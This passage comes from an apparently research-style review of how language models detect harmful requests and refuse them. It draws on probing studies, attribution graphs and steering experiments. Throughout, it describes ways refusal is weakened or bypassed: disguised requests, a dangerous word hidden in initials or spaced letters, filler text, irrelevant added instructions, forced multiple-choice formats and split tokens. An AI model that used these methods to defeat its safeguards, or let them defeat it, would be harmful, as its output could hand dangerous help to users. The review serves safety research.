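The rise is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers fitted a new direction at every layer, so the curve doesn't track a single quantity and could rise just because later layers separate the two groups more cleanly. The pattern also varied with the kind of harm. $p_l$ increased at 83% of the steps from one layer to the next for prompts that disguised a harmful request, but at only 58% for prompts about social stereotypes.

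In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a classifier that sorted prompts into ten categories of harm reached an average AUROC of 0.903 using the last prompt token's representation after the first layer, and it improved only moderately in later layers. After one layer, that representation can contain little more than a mixture of the prompt's individual words. The words alone therefore carry a good deal of information about the type of harm, which leaves less for later layers to compute.

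Mohammad and Bayazıt also compared token positions using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. For the Llama model, a classifier scored 86.3 with the last token, 84.1 with the average of all tokens and 80.6 with the first. This order is consistent with the model gathering the request near the end. But the first token scored within six points of the last, even though it cannot attend to anything after it, and random directions at the last token scored 77.2. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on the model gathering the request in one place.

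### What reaches the end of the prompt

Interventions can show whether the end of the prompt affects what the model does. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran six small models on both prompts, copied some activations $M$ from the harmless run into the harmful one, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards the harmless case:

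$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}} \rVert - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harm}}(M) - P_{\text{safe}} \rVert$$

$P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{safe}}$ are the probabilities of every possible next token after the harmful and safe prompts, and $P^{*}_{\text{harm}}(M)$ gives the probabilities after the harmful prompt when the researchers replace $M$. A positive value means $M$ helps cause the difference between the two runs.

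When the researchers divided each prompt into four equal parts, the last part had by far the largest effect in all six models, mainly in late layers. The two middle parts had small effects in early layers, but these disappeared in late layers. This is consistent with information moving towards the end of the prompt as the model processes it.

However, some of this pattern would appear for any task. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, and in late layers, few layers remain in which other positions can affect that vector. In several of the published pairs, the words that differ are also at or near the end. The measure also tracks any change in the model's predictions, whether or not it involves refusal. In the bomb and book example, replacing a late layer changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", neither of which would begin a refusal.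 Four of the six models were base models, with no chat training to make them refuse.

Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that no single token accounts for the whole effect. Copying one token's harmless activation to every position in its quarter of the prompt had much less effect than replacing each position's activation with its own harmless counterpart. But overwriting a token's activation with its neighbour's also destroys information, which could explain the weaker result. When they replaced just one token's activation with its own counterpart, the largest effect was close to the largest for a whole quarter, so one token near the end may carry most of the signal. The meaning view is compatible with either possibility, provided that the activations near the end contain information from the rest of the request.

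Li and Harris tested more directly whether a single position can carry a sign of harm. A probe on the final input token separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. They then copied that token's activation from a harmful prompt into the same position in a harmless one. This changed the refusal framing of the reply, but the reply was still about the harmless task. The result suggests that the last token carries a fairly general signal that the request is harmful, separate from the details of what the user wants.

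### When the wording changes

A mechanism that responds to meaning should give similar results when the same request is worded differently. Models' refusal behavior partly fits this prediction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that one small model refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them and 12% of harmless prompts with them. Another model, however, refused 59% of the harmless prompts with alarming words.

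Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for attention heads that keep signalling harm when other text disguises a request. They paired harmful requests that Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models refused with disguised versions that the same models answered, and measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction. In the layers they analysed, 80 heads in Llama 3 and 43 in Llama 2 responded about equally to both versions. Another 17 in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the disguised version, while some other heads responded less strongly to it.

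The signal was weaker but still present in the middle layers when the model failed to refuse. Average activity in those layers' heads was 72% of its level on plain requests in Llama 3 and 56% in Llama 2. Suppressing the heads whose response had grown reduced that activity by a further 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2.

It is less clear that these heads respond to meaning. Yin and colleagues measured how much of each head's response came from the words of the original request and how much from the surrounding text. The heads that became stronger responded to the request much like the ones that became weaker. The stronger heads' extra activity came from the surrounding text, so they may have been reacting to something suspicious in the disguise. The heads with a stable response are better evidence that heads respond to meaning, but the original request was still in the prompt, so they could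 have been responding to its words.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They tested 15 chat models on harmful and harmless requests that had new wording, persuasive framing or added text around them. Readings at the last template token before the reply largely tracked whether the model refused, while readings at the last token of the instruction were mostly independent of refusal. The model has processed the whole request by the end of the instruction, so the readings there are the better test of whether it represents the request's meaning. Zhao and colleagues had built a harm detector for this position that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. In every model, a simple classifier based on words and two-word phrases ranked the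 prompts by harm more accurately than this detector. Better probes only matched a classifier that used sentence summaries from a separate language model.

If the last token of the instruction encoded the full meaning of the request, a probe there should do better than this. But the probes must have missed something that the refusal mechanism uses, because their readings at that position caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused.

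### Complete sentences and interrupted ones

Nearly all of these experiments used intact requests. In an ordinary sentence, grammar shows which words belong together. In "cleaning with bleach and ammonia", "and" joins the two products and "with" marks both as things to clean with. Scattering the words removes such cues or separates the words with unrelated text, so the model has to work out which words belong together before it can judge the request. A model that can combine words within a sentence might still fail at this.

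Two of the studies put extra text between the request and the point where the researchers measured harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt added harmless tokens to the end of disguised harmful prompts. Their detector's F1 score fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200. Weng and colleagues examined six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. Detection became clearer again just before the answer, where the push towards refusal also suddenly became strong.

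A harm signal can evidently persist through a fair amount of later text. But in both cases the model could combine the parts of the request before the extra text began, and written reasoning may also repeat the request. A more direct test would use a long advertising brief that mentions bleach in one paragraph and ammonia several paragraphs later, and compare it with briefs of the same length that mention only one of them. If distance matters little, the features for the danger of mixing the two products should activate only in the brief that mentions both, and the model should refuse only that one.

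## The view that refusal depends on whether the parts are joined in time

The third view adds a time limit to the meaning view, so a model may still answer a scattered request if it works out the meaning too late.

A model can join the parts too late, when too few layers remain to act on the combined request or when it has already begun a sentence that it may continue instead of refusing. Since the model can still join the parts later in its reply, the view predicts late refusals as well as missing ones. A refusal when the model never joined the parts would count against the view, as would a harmful answer when it joined them in time.

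### How an attribution graph traces a reply

The main evidence comes from attribution graphs, the method behind the bleach and ammonia result. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output token and how they affected each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the model's MLPs with a feature network, such as the one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and keep the model's attention layers. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position.

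For a small 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back whatever the features fail to reproduce. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which make the output match exactly but have no interpretation.

They also fix every attention weight at the value it had in the original run. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ then becomes a simple product:

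$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source is, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt, and $h_t$ is the total input to the later feature. Because the contributions add up to $h_t$, a researcher can start from the first word of a refusal and trace the largest ones backwards. The result describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the same features in the original model, as they did for the bleach and ammonia refusal.

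Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, whose acronym a model has to complete. In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their word's first letter in the right position. These letter features contribute directly to the output and activate a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole. That feature only makes those letters more likely as the next token, so a model can spell a word this way without activating any features for what the word means.

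### A word that the model writes before representing it

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a phrase of harmless words whose initials spell "bomb", and asked it to put the word together and explain how to make one. The model began its reply with the word and refused only after its first sentence.

The attribution graph suggests that the model spelled the word correctly without first representing a bomb internally. Features for the separate words combined with features for taking initials, and each combination promoted one letter. These contributions came together only at the output, where they made the correct word the most likely token. The model's errors are consistent with this. It nearly always got the first three letters right but gave a probability of about 10% to misspelled endings, which would be surprising if it had already selected the whole word.

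So refusal had little to respond to at the generation boundary. Two features there that seem related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 2% of their level on a direct question about making a bomb. A third, less specific feature reached 30%.

The model kept going after it wrote "bomb", although the word was then in the text as its own token, so a dangerous word alone was not enough to make it refuse. Lindsey and colleagues found two plausible harm features active on the written word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their level on the direct question. The next few tokens came mainly from copying and grammar. The researchers suggest that the model now had features for bombs and features for a how-to request, but that its attention heads had not joined the two. Features for *making a bomb* became active only when the model restated the task in its own reply, where they reached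 about 80% of their level on the direct question.

To test this explanation, the researchers activated one of the "make a bomb" features earlier, on the written word. This activated harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. They also tried features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally. These raised the probability of an immediate refusal to at most 6% at any strength tested, although they sometimes brought the later refusal forward. This comparison is the best evidence for the third view because it separates the effect of the word from the effect of the combined request. However, the intervention was strong. The researchers set the feature to ten times its later natural level, and it produced a refusal only when they let the attention patterns change in response.

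Even after the model had joined the parts, it did not refuse straight away. Just after the restatement, the probability that it would break off and refuse was about 5%. Slightly later, about 30% of its possible continuations still avoided giving instructions. After one more word, it almost always carried on to the end of the clause or sentence. The refusal came when harmful-request features combined with features for the start of a new sentence. Commitment to an answer therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and grammar can strengthen it. Replacing one of the harmless words in the phrase also changed the timing, making the model likely to refuse right after the restatement.

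In other tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a word before writing it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for rhyming couplets, features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the features for one rhyme word, the model ended the line with a different one. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In a poem, the model has to prepare for the last word because the rest of the line must lead up to it. The initials task didn't require the model to represent the word's meaning before writing it, which may be why the model used the simpler letter-by-letter route.

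### The same word in spaced letters

Chen and Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), tried the same word with spaces between its letters. The model refused at once, seemingly more readily than when they asked directly. They had expected a result between those for the direct question and the initials.

The graph contains a path from the separate letters to features for bombs, then to features for harmful requests, and then to the refusal. Separating the letters of a dangerous word therefore does not by itself prevent refusal. The letters were easier to join here than in the initials case, where the model first had to extract each letter from a longer word. That may explain why the model assembled the word before replying here but not in the initials case, though the researchers did not test this.

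However, the graph had no features for *making* a bomb, and the word "make" contributed only weakly. This led Chen and Lindsey to predict that the model would refuse even if they asked how to *detect* a bomb. It did, and its reply opened in nearly the same words, as though they had asked about creating explosives. They then compared the two questions across the different spellings:

| How the prompt gives the word | Question about making one | Question about detecting one |
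|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling | Refuses at once | Answers |
| Spaced letters | Refuses at once | Refuses at once |
| Initials of other words | Begins to answer, then refuses | Answers |

The model distinguishes the two questions before it replies when the normal spelling is used, but only after it has started replying when initials are used. Both patterns fit the third view. With spaced letters, the model refuses without distinguishing the questions at all or joining the action to the object, so not every refusal requires the whole request to be joined.

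The cause of the spaced-letter refusals is unclear. One feature for bombs promotes several harmful-request features, but it was more active on the normally spelled question about detection, which the model answered. When Chen and Lindsey traced the harmful-request features back, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spacing resembles jailbreak attempts the model saw in training, but they found no feature for disguised text. If they are right, the unusual spelling is itself a cue for refusal, which would be a version of the word view.

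A second graph, traced back from the word "creating", suggests that the refusal mentions creating explosives because the model had already begun to refuse and completed the sentence with something harmful that involves bombs, not because it had misread "detect" as "make". When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features at this point, the sentence ended in "bomb detection", so the model still had access to the original request. The wording of a refusal is therefore poor evidence of which request the model represented when it decided to refuse.

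### How much the two cases can support

Both case studies examine the same model, released in October 2024, and each uses only a handful of prompts. Chen and Lindsey's results come from a collection of preliminary notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Each study separated only four letters, which were close together, and neither tested whole words or clauses with long stretches of text between them.

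The method also works worst on the strange text that matters here, because the feature network learns from ordinary text and reproduces other text less well. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software in scrambled lettering, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled part was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This weakens any claim that a representation was absent. Lindsey and colleagues report that nothing represented the whole word before the model wrote it, but the word could have been present in a form that their features did not capture.

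People also label the features, and the labels can be wrong. In Anthropic's public examples, some features in the spaced-letters graph looked specific to making bombs, but Chen and Lindsey found that one of them was just as active on a username containing "bomb" or on a bomb emoji. The third view depends on the difference between "bomb" and "making a bomb", so a mistake like this could change the interpretation of either case.

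For scattered requests, the method's most serious gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the late refusal to attention heads that failed to join two sets of features, but their graphs cannot show that failure directly. The steering result supports their explanation but doesn't identify the heads or show what kept them from connecting the features.

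Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention patterns. They break down the match between a head's query and key vectors into pairs of features, some of which raise attention while others lower it.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), applied this approach to harmful intent. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. A feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which answer was right. With the harmful statement present, a feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative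 interacted with harm features at earlier positions. This interaction reduced the attention that some heads, which usually carry the right option forward, paid to that option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

This shows that attention can connect a stated intention with a separate question before the model answers. But the statement was harmful by itself and the question followed directly, so the model did not have to combine distant pieces to detect the harm. The model also gave wrong answers instead of openly refusing. The experiment comes closer than most to testing a scattered request, and it suggests that researchers could now properly trace how a model processes one.

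Newer models may join the parts earlier. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two conditions researchers have used to test whether a model plans a word. The model must represent the word before writing it, and the representation must affect what it writes. By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes but not the word spelled by the initials. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links this kind of planning to model size, so a larger model might represent the hidden word, and perhaps the request, before it replies. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a model that writes out its reasoning, mapping how its computation differs from that of its base model. Neither 2026 paper repeats the initials experiment.

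One model's refusal circuit also may not carry over to others. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: example replies, example replies with reasoning about why a request is harmful, and pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In the Llama and Qwen models, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked from about layer 22 onwards and then declined, except after training with reasoning, when it rose gradually through the network. The preference method used a partly different dataset, so the training method may not explain every difference. Still, if refusal builds up at different depths in different models, the latest layer at which joining the parts can help will probably differ too.

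### When joining the parts in time is not enough

The third view also needs an account of when a model commits to its answer. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, looked for that moment in Gemma-3-27B, an open model. They used a second model to translate Gemma's activations into short English descriptions, and a language model to classify each description as neutral, concerned about safety, or refusing. Their test set had 20 harmful medical requests and 20 harmless ones.

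Gemma refused 14 of the harmful requests. In 11 of those 14, the descriptions mentioned safety concerns while the model was processing the request. They mentioned none for the harmless requests. Descriptions of a refusal appeared at that stage in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model was writing its answer. Safety concerns also appeared for the six harmful requests that Gemma answered, but no refusal formed.

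Hauke and colleagues conclude that refusal is determined only when the model starts to generate text, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample. The translations came from a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, so a refusal signal could have existed elsewhere. The translating model may also add likely content that the layer does not contain. These limits do not account as easily for the six requests that the model answered even though signs of concern appeared early, since those requests were ordinary and overt, with no parts to join. Li and Harris used a probe and also found that early signs of danger did not always lead to refusal. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 already had a positive danger signal at layer 20 but still ended in a harmful answer.

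If the third view is right, models that write out their reasoning should have an advantage, because they can assemble a scattered request in words before they answer it. *Recoverable but Unused* reports that asking a model to decode a rewritten request before answering restores refusal when the decoding is accurate. Written reasoning can also help sustain a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in a reasoning model built on Llama depended on both the activations and the written reasoning, so changing the activations alone had less effect while the original reasoning stayed in place.

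But a model with extra time does not necessarily use it. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models had been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. While the models processed harmful prompts, the refusal signal was fairly similar in both kinds. At the first token of the reply, it stayed high in the chat models and dropped sharply in the reasoning models, though the drop was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the other two.

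The researchers then started the reasoning with a single safety-related word, which cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based model and from 49% to 20% in the smaller Qwen-based one. Adding the refusal direction at the same position cut them to 7% and 15%. They also trained an artificial token to promote safe answers. Placed at the end of the prompt, it reduced harmful answers in the Llama-based model to 2%, but at the beginning it left them at 42%. A safety signal in these models therefore has to be present at the right point, and an early one can fade before it affects the answer.

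In other reasoning models, the signal lasts longer and then falls. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to estimate at every token whether the model would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the score rose as they processed the harmful prompt, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and collapsed at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no collapse. The researchers traced the collapse to a small set of attention heads that lowered the score at those tokens. Switching off a few percent of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%.

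The probe was trained on refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so a high score during the reasoning may partly reflect the harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. Either way, information about harm was available long before the answer but did not produce a refusal. Similarly, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that models refuse harmful objectives much less reliably when they have to infer them than when the text states them. Joining the parts before the reply gives a model the chance to refuse a scattered request, but something else has to link what it has recognised to what it writes.

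## Whether attention and parallel tasks keep a scattered request intact

A model can combine the parts of a scattered request only if it can still detect them among the other text and identify them as parts of one request. The most direct test would mix unrelated words into harmful requests and measure the projection on the refusal direction at the generation boundary, but no published study appears to have done this. The available evidence comes from studies that test these steps separately, mostly on harmless text, and from a few measurements of refusal on prompts altered in other ways.

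### Reading tokens that are far apart

Attention can reach distant tokens, so an attention head at "boat" in "fold Tuesday drizzle paper northerly mild boat" can still give "paper" a high weight. But the head's weights add up to one, so every extra word takes a share of them.

The size of that share depends on how well the head distinguishes relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. A head turns its match scores into weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that $k$ tokens of a request all score $a$ higher than the other $n-k$ tokens in the prompt. The request's share of the attention is then

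$$\text{share} = \frac{k\,e^{a}}{k\,e^{a} + (n-k)}$$

With four relevant tokens and $a = 3$, each relevant token gets about 20 times the weight of an irrelevant one. The request's share is then 0.95 in a prompt of 8 tokens, 0.87 in one of 16 and 0.17 in one of 400. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any real model. They also depend heavily on $a$. With $a = 1$, the share falls to 0.48 at 16 tokens, but with $a = 6.5$ it is still 0.87 at 400, because the $a$ required to maintain a given share grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant tokens.

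So if a head picks out the request reasonably well, a few words of filler barely weaken how well it reads the request's tokens. If refusal fails on a lightly mixed request, the more likely cause is that the model doesn't combine what it has read. This assumes that mixing leaves $a$ unchanged, but $a$ could fall if a head forms its query from a phrase that the filler has broken up.

Irrelevant text can disrupt real models more than the example suggests. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested five open base models on simple questions preceded by irrelevant sentences. In their running example, placing "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds relative to a word whose score didn't change to about a third. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3.

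The model still had the information about the subject that early MLPs add at the subject's position, effectively unchanged. Part of the damage came from a small group of heads at the last position, which shifted some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence. Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into a part from that sentence and a part from everything else. The part from that sentence had almost no direct effect on the right answer's score. The score fell because the part from the question weakened, as the dilution argument predicts.

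The researchers then blocked these heads from attending to the irrelevant text. If a head had placed a fraction $p$ of its attention on that text, blocking multiplies its remaining weights by $1/(1-p)$. Across four tasks, doing this to about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the accuracy lost because of the irrelevant text.

So dilution can be serious in particular heads while the rest of the model still represents the subject well. If refusal relies on a few heads at the end of the prompt, such as the harmful detection heads that Chu and colleagues identified, a little filler might weaken refusal more than the model's understanding. This is a guess, because these were base models answering harmless questions, and in the head analysis the irrelevant text came before the question and did not interrupt it.

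### Where nearness still matters

Comparing content alone would make "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look alike to a head, so models also encode position. Many open models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score between a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (R_i q_i)^{\top}(R_j k_j) = q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

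The score depends only on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. After training, one head may give higher scores to the token just before the current one, while another may score tokens almost regardless of distance. Filler between the words of a request disrupts the first head but has little effect on the second.

Early layers seem to depend a good deal on nearby tokens. Tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, and *From Tokens to Words* (2024) presents evidence that models reassemble these pieces as a core part of their processing. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that models also combine the words in multi-word names, such as "Beats Music", and stresses the role of positional information.

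In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how the pieces of a word combine. They split words that Llama 2 normally reads as single tokens into two pieces, then compared the late-layer vector at the second piece with the vector for the whole word. The similarity varied widely between splits. It was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

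To find the cause, they copied activations from successful splits into failed ones that ended in the same piece. Copying the output of the second attention layer closed 53% of the gap between the failed split and the successful word. When the splits shared their first piece and differed in the second, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information from the first piece to the second, and the MLP combines the two. This early step matters much more within words than between them. Copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

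Words split into more pieces took more layers to assemble. The last position contained most of the information needed for a two-piece word by layer 2 of 32 and for a six-piece word by layer 6. The pieces between the first and last helped pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all of them at once, similarity to the whole word dropped by as much as 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The type of position encoding also affected speed. In tests on twelve models, those with rotary encoding assembled two-piece words within 1 to 5 layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10.

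The pieces were always adjacent in these experiments, so the effect of scattering them can only be inferred. A word with its own token doesn't need assembling, so filler around it can't disrupt its assembly. A familiar phrase is more vulnerable. If early layers normally join its words through heads that favour neighbouring tokens, filler between the words stops those heads from joining them directly, and it is unclear whether the filler's positions would pass the information along. Later heads that match content could still join the words, but fewer layers would be left to act on the result, which is the concern behind the third view.

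### Working out which words belong together

To recognize a scattered request, a model has to tell the request's words apart from the text around them. *Word-Level Text Unmixing via Evidence-Preserving Ownership Routing with Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by interleaving two to four harmless texts word by word and asking models to recover the originals. In the most controlled test, the mixtures were 16 to 32 words long, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, made errors on 38% of the words, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 68%.

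The mixtures were rarely ambiguous. A human reviewer examined 120 of them and found only two in which the words could plausibly be divided another way. But the error rates overstate how often the models divided the words wrongly, because the models had to copy out every word, and dropping or changing one also counted against them. Qwen3.8-Max preserved the full set of words in only 68% of cases.

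He and colleagues avoided the copying problem by training a small, 4-billion-parameter model to label each word with the text it came from. Training raised the share of words it labelled correctly from 53% to 75%, but it still assigned a quarter of them to the wrong text.

Two texts could be easier to separate when their words strictly alternated than when they were only partly mixed, because strict alternation leaves little doubt about which text the next word belongs to. Texts on similar subjects were harder to separate. The number of words inserted into a request is therefore a poor measure of how hard the request is to reassemble. Random filler such as "Tuesday drizzle" probably interferes less than a second coherent text on a related subject.

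A refusal mechanism doesn't need to recover the filler, and a few correctly grouped words may be enough to reveal what the user wants. Poor results on full separation therefore don't imply that refusal would fail, though they make it doubtful that models reliably separate mixed text in a single pass.

### Carrying out several tasks at once

If the surrounding text contains a task of its own, the model also has to handle two tasks in the same prompt. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, found that models can work on several tasks in one pass, and they named this task superposition. (It has nothing to do with the superposition of features, in which a network stores many concepts in few neurons.)

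They gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts with 20 examples of each of several tasks, in random order, followed by one new input. One prompt mixed sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B spread nearly all of its probability over the four correct answers, giving them 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. The researchers summarise the behaviour with a simple mixture:

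$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is what the model would answer if it were doing only one task, and the second is how strongly the prompt suggests that task. Xiong and colleagues call this an over-simplification, and the models did depart from it. They favoured some tasks over others even though every task had the same number of examples. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, in upper or lower case, all three models assigned almost no probability to the last-letter answers.

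Models can do this without training on mixed prompts. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained a single task, such as returning the second character of a string or returning the sixth. When they gave it a prompt with equal numbers of examples of those two tasks, it divided its probability about equally between the two answers.

They also proved that a transformer with seven layers and $K$ heads per layer can carry out $K$ tasks in superposition. In their construction, separate heads apply each candidate task $g_i$ to every example input $x^{(j)}$ in the prompt. The network compares the results with the example answers $y^{(j)}$ and marks the tasks that match. Attention then averages these marks over the $m$ examples at the last position, which gives each task a weight:

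$$w_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\lVert g_i(x^{(j)}) - y^{(j)} \rVert_1 \approx 0\,\right]$$

Finally, the network applies every task to the new input and weights the answers by $w_i$. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

Real models seem to combine tasks in a related way, using task vectors, which are activations that encode which task the examples define. In Llama-3 8B, the vector for a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, and its position depended on the proportion of examples of each task. When the researchers inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model assigned probability to both tasks' answers. It also produced more irrelevant output than with real mixed examples, so averaging explains only part of how the model handles mixed prompts.

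Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of six tasks that each transformed a number. Larger models generally had more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs, and their probabilities more closely matched each task's share of the examples.

The study supports only the claim that a second task in the prompt need not displace the first. It doesn't show that a model can assemble a scattered request. Every task was harmless, and the prompts mixed whole examples, each with its input and answer side by side, so the model never had to collect the parts of one instruction from among the parts of another.

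Later work explains how the examples combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, summed the outputs of the attention heads that carry task information to the last token. They obtained this vector for the full prompt, and then again with the last token able to attend only to one example and the new input. In their main model, Gemma-2 2B, a weighted sum of the single-example vectors came close to the full one:

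$$v_{\text{full}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The average cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.925. Inserting the reconstructed vector into prompts without examples also reproduced most of the full vector's effect.

Later examples usually received more attention, but the weights also depended on how informative each example was. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one task. The heads gave more attention to the examples that fitted only one, and this preference grew when the examples could exchange information through attention.

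Adding up contributions works here because at least some examples identify the task on their own. None of the words "fold", "paper" and "boat" identifies the request for a paper boat by itself. A sum of what each word contributes would contain the parts of the request, but not necessarily the relation between them. Some part of the model would still have to combine the words, as Lindsey and colleagues observed with "make" and "bomb".

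Xiong and colleagues also report that task superposition usually disappears after the first token, when the output settles on one task. If refusing competes with answering in the same way, a harmless task in the prompt could make the first word of a refusal less likely, and a different first token could commit the model to answering. This is speculative, and the model could not be fully committed, since Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the bomb request after writing a full sentence.

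### What happens to refusal when a prompt contains something else

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a second instruction can interfere with refusal. It reports that adding neutral instructions to a prompt can make models of various types and sizes refuse harmful goals less often. This is hard to explain with the word view if the alarming words are still there. It is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the meaning view, because a neutral instruction doesn't make the goal less harmful.

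To investigate the cause, the researchers examined Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They found directions related to refusal, harm and instructions by taking differences between average activations, the method used to identify the refusal direction. These directions partly overlapped, in ways that varied across layers. The researchers also found evidence that neutral instructions change how the activations involved in refusing are arranged.

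Steering experiments suggest that an extra task changes the conditions under which the usual refusal signal leads to a refusal, rather than only weakening that signal. Once the added instructions were present, a refusal vector built from prompts without them was not enough to restore refusal, but vectors related to instructions rather than refusal could restore it. If the instructions had only weakened the refusal signal, adding more of it should have helped.

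This matters for measuring refusal on scattered requests, since a direction built from plain requests may work differently when the prompt contains other material. But the analysis of the internal geometry covers only one small model. Adding an instruction also differs from scattering a request, because it gives the model another task but can leave the words of the harmful goal together. Random filler separates those words without adding a task, so it may affect refusal differently.

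The required form of the answer may have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, in open-ended and multiple-choice form. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations on the multiple-choice version aligned less with the refusal direction than activations on open-ended questions that the model refused. In Qwen3-8B, the difference was close to zero and was based on few refused questions. Using only refused questions for the open-ended side also tends to raise its measured alignment. Still, the Llama result suggests that a change in the refusal signal can come from the task format rather than from difficulty in reading the question.

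Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) came closest to studying scattered requests in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. They measured refusal after splitting the words of harmful requests into smaller tokens than usual, without changing any characters. They trained a probe on normally tokenized prompts to separate harmful from harmless ones at the last template token of OLMo-2-7B, an open chat model.

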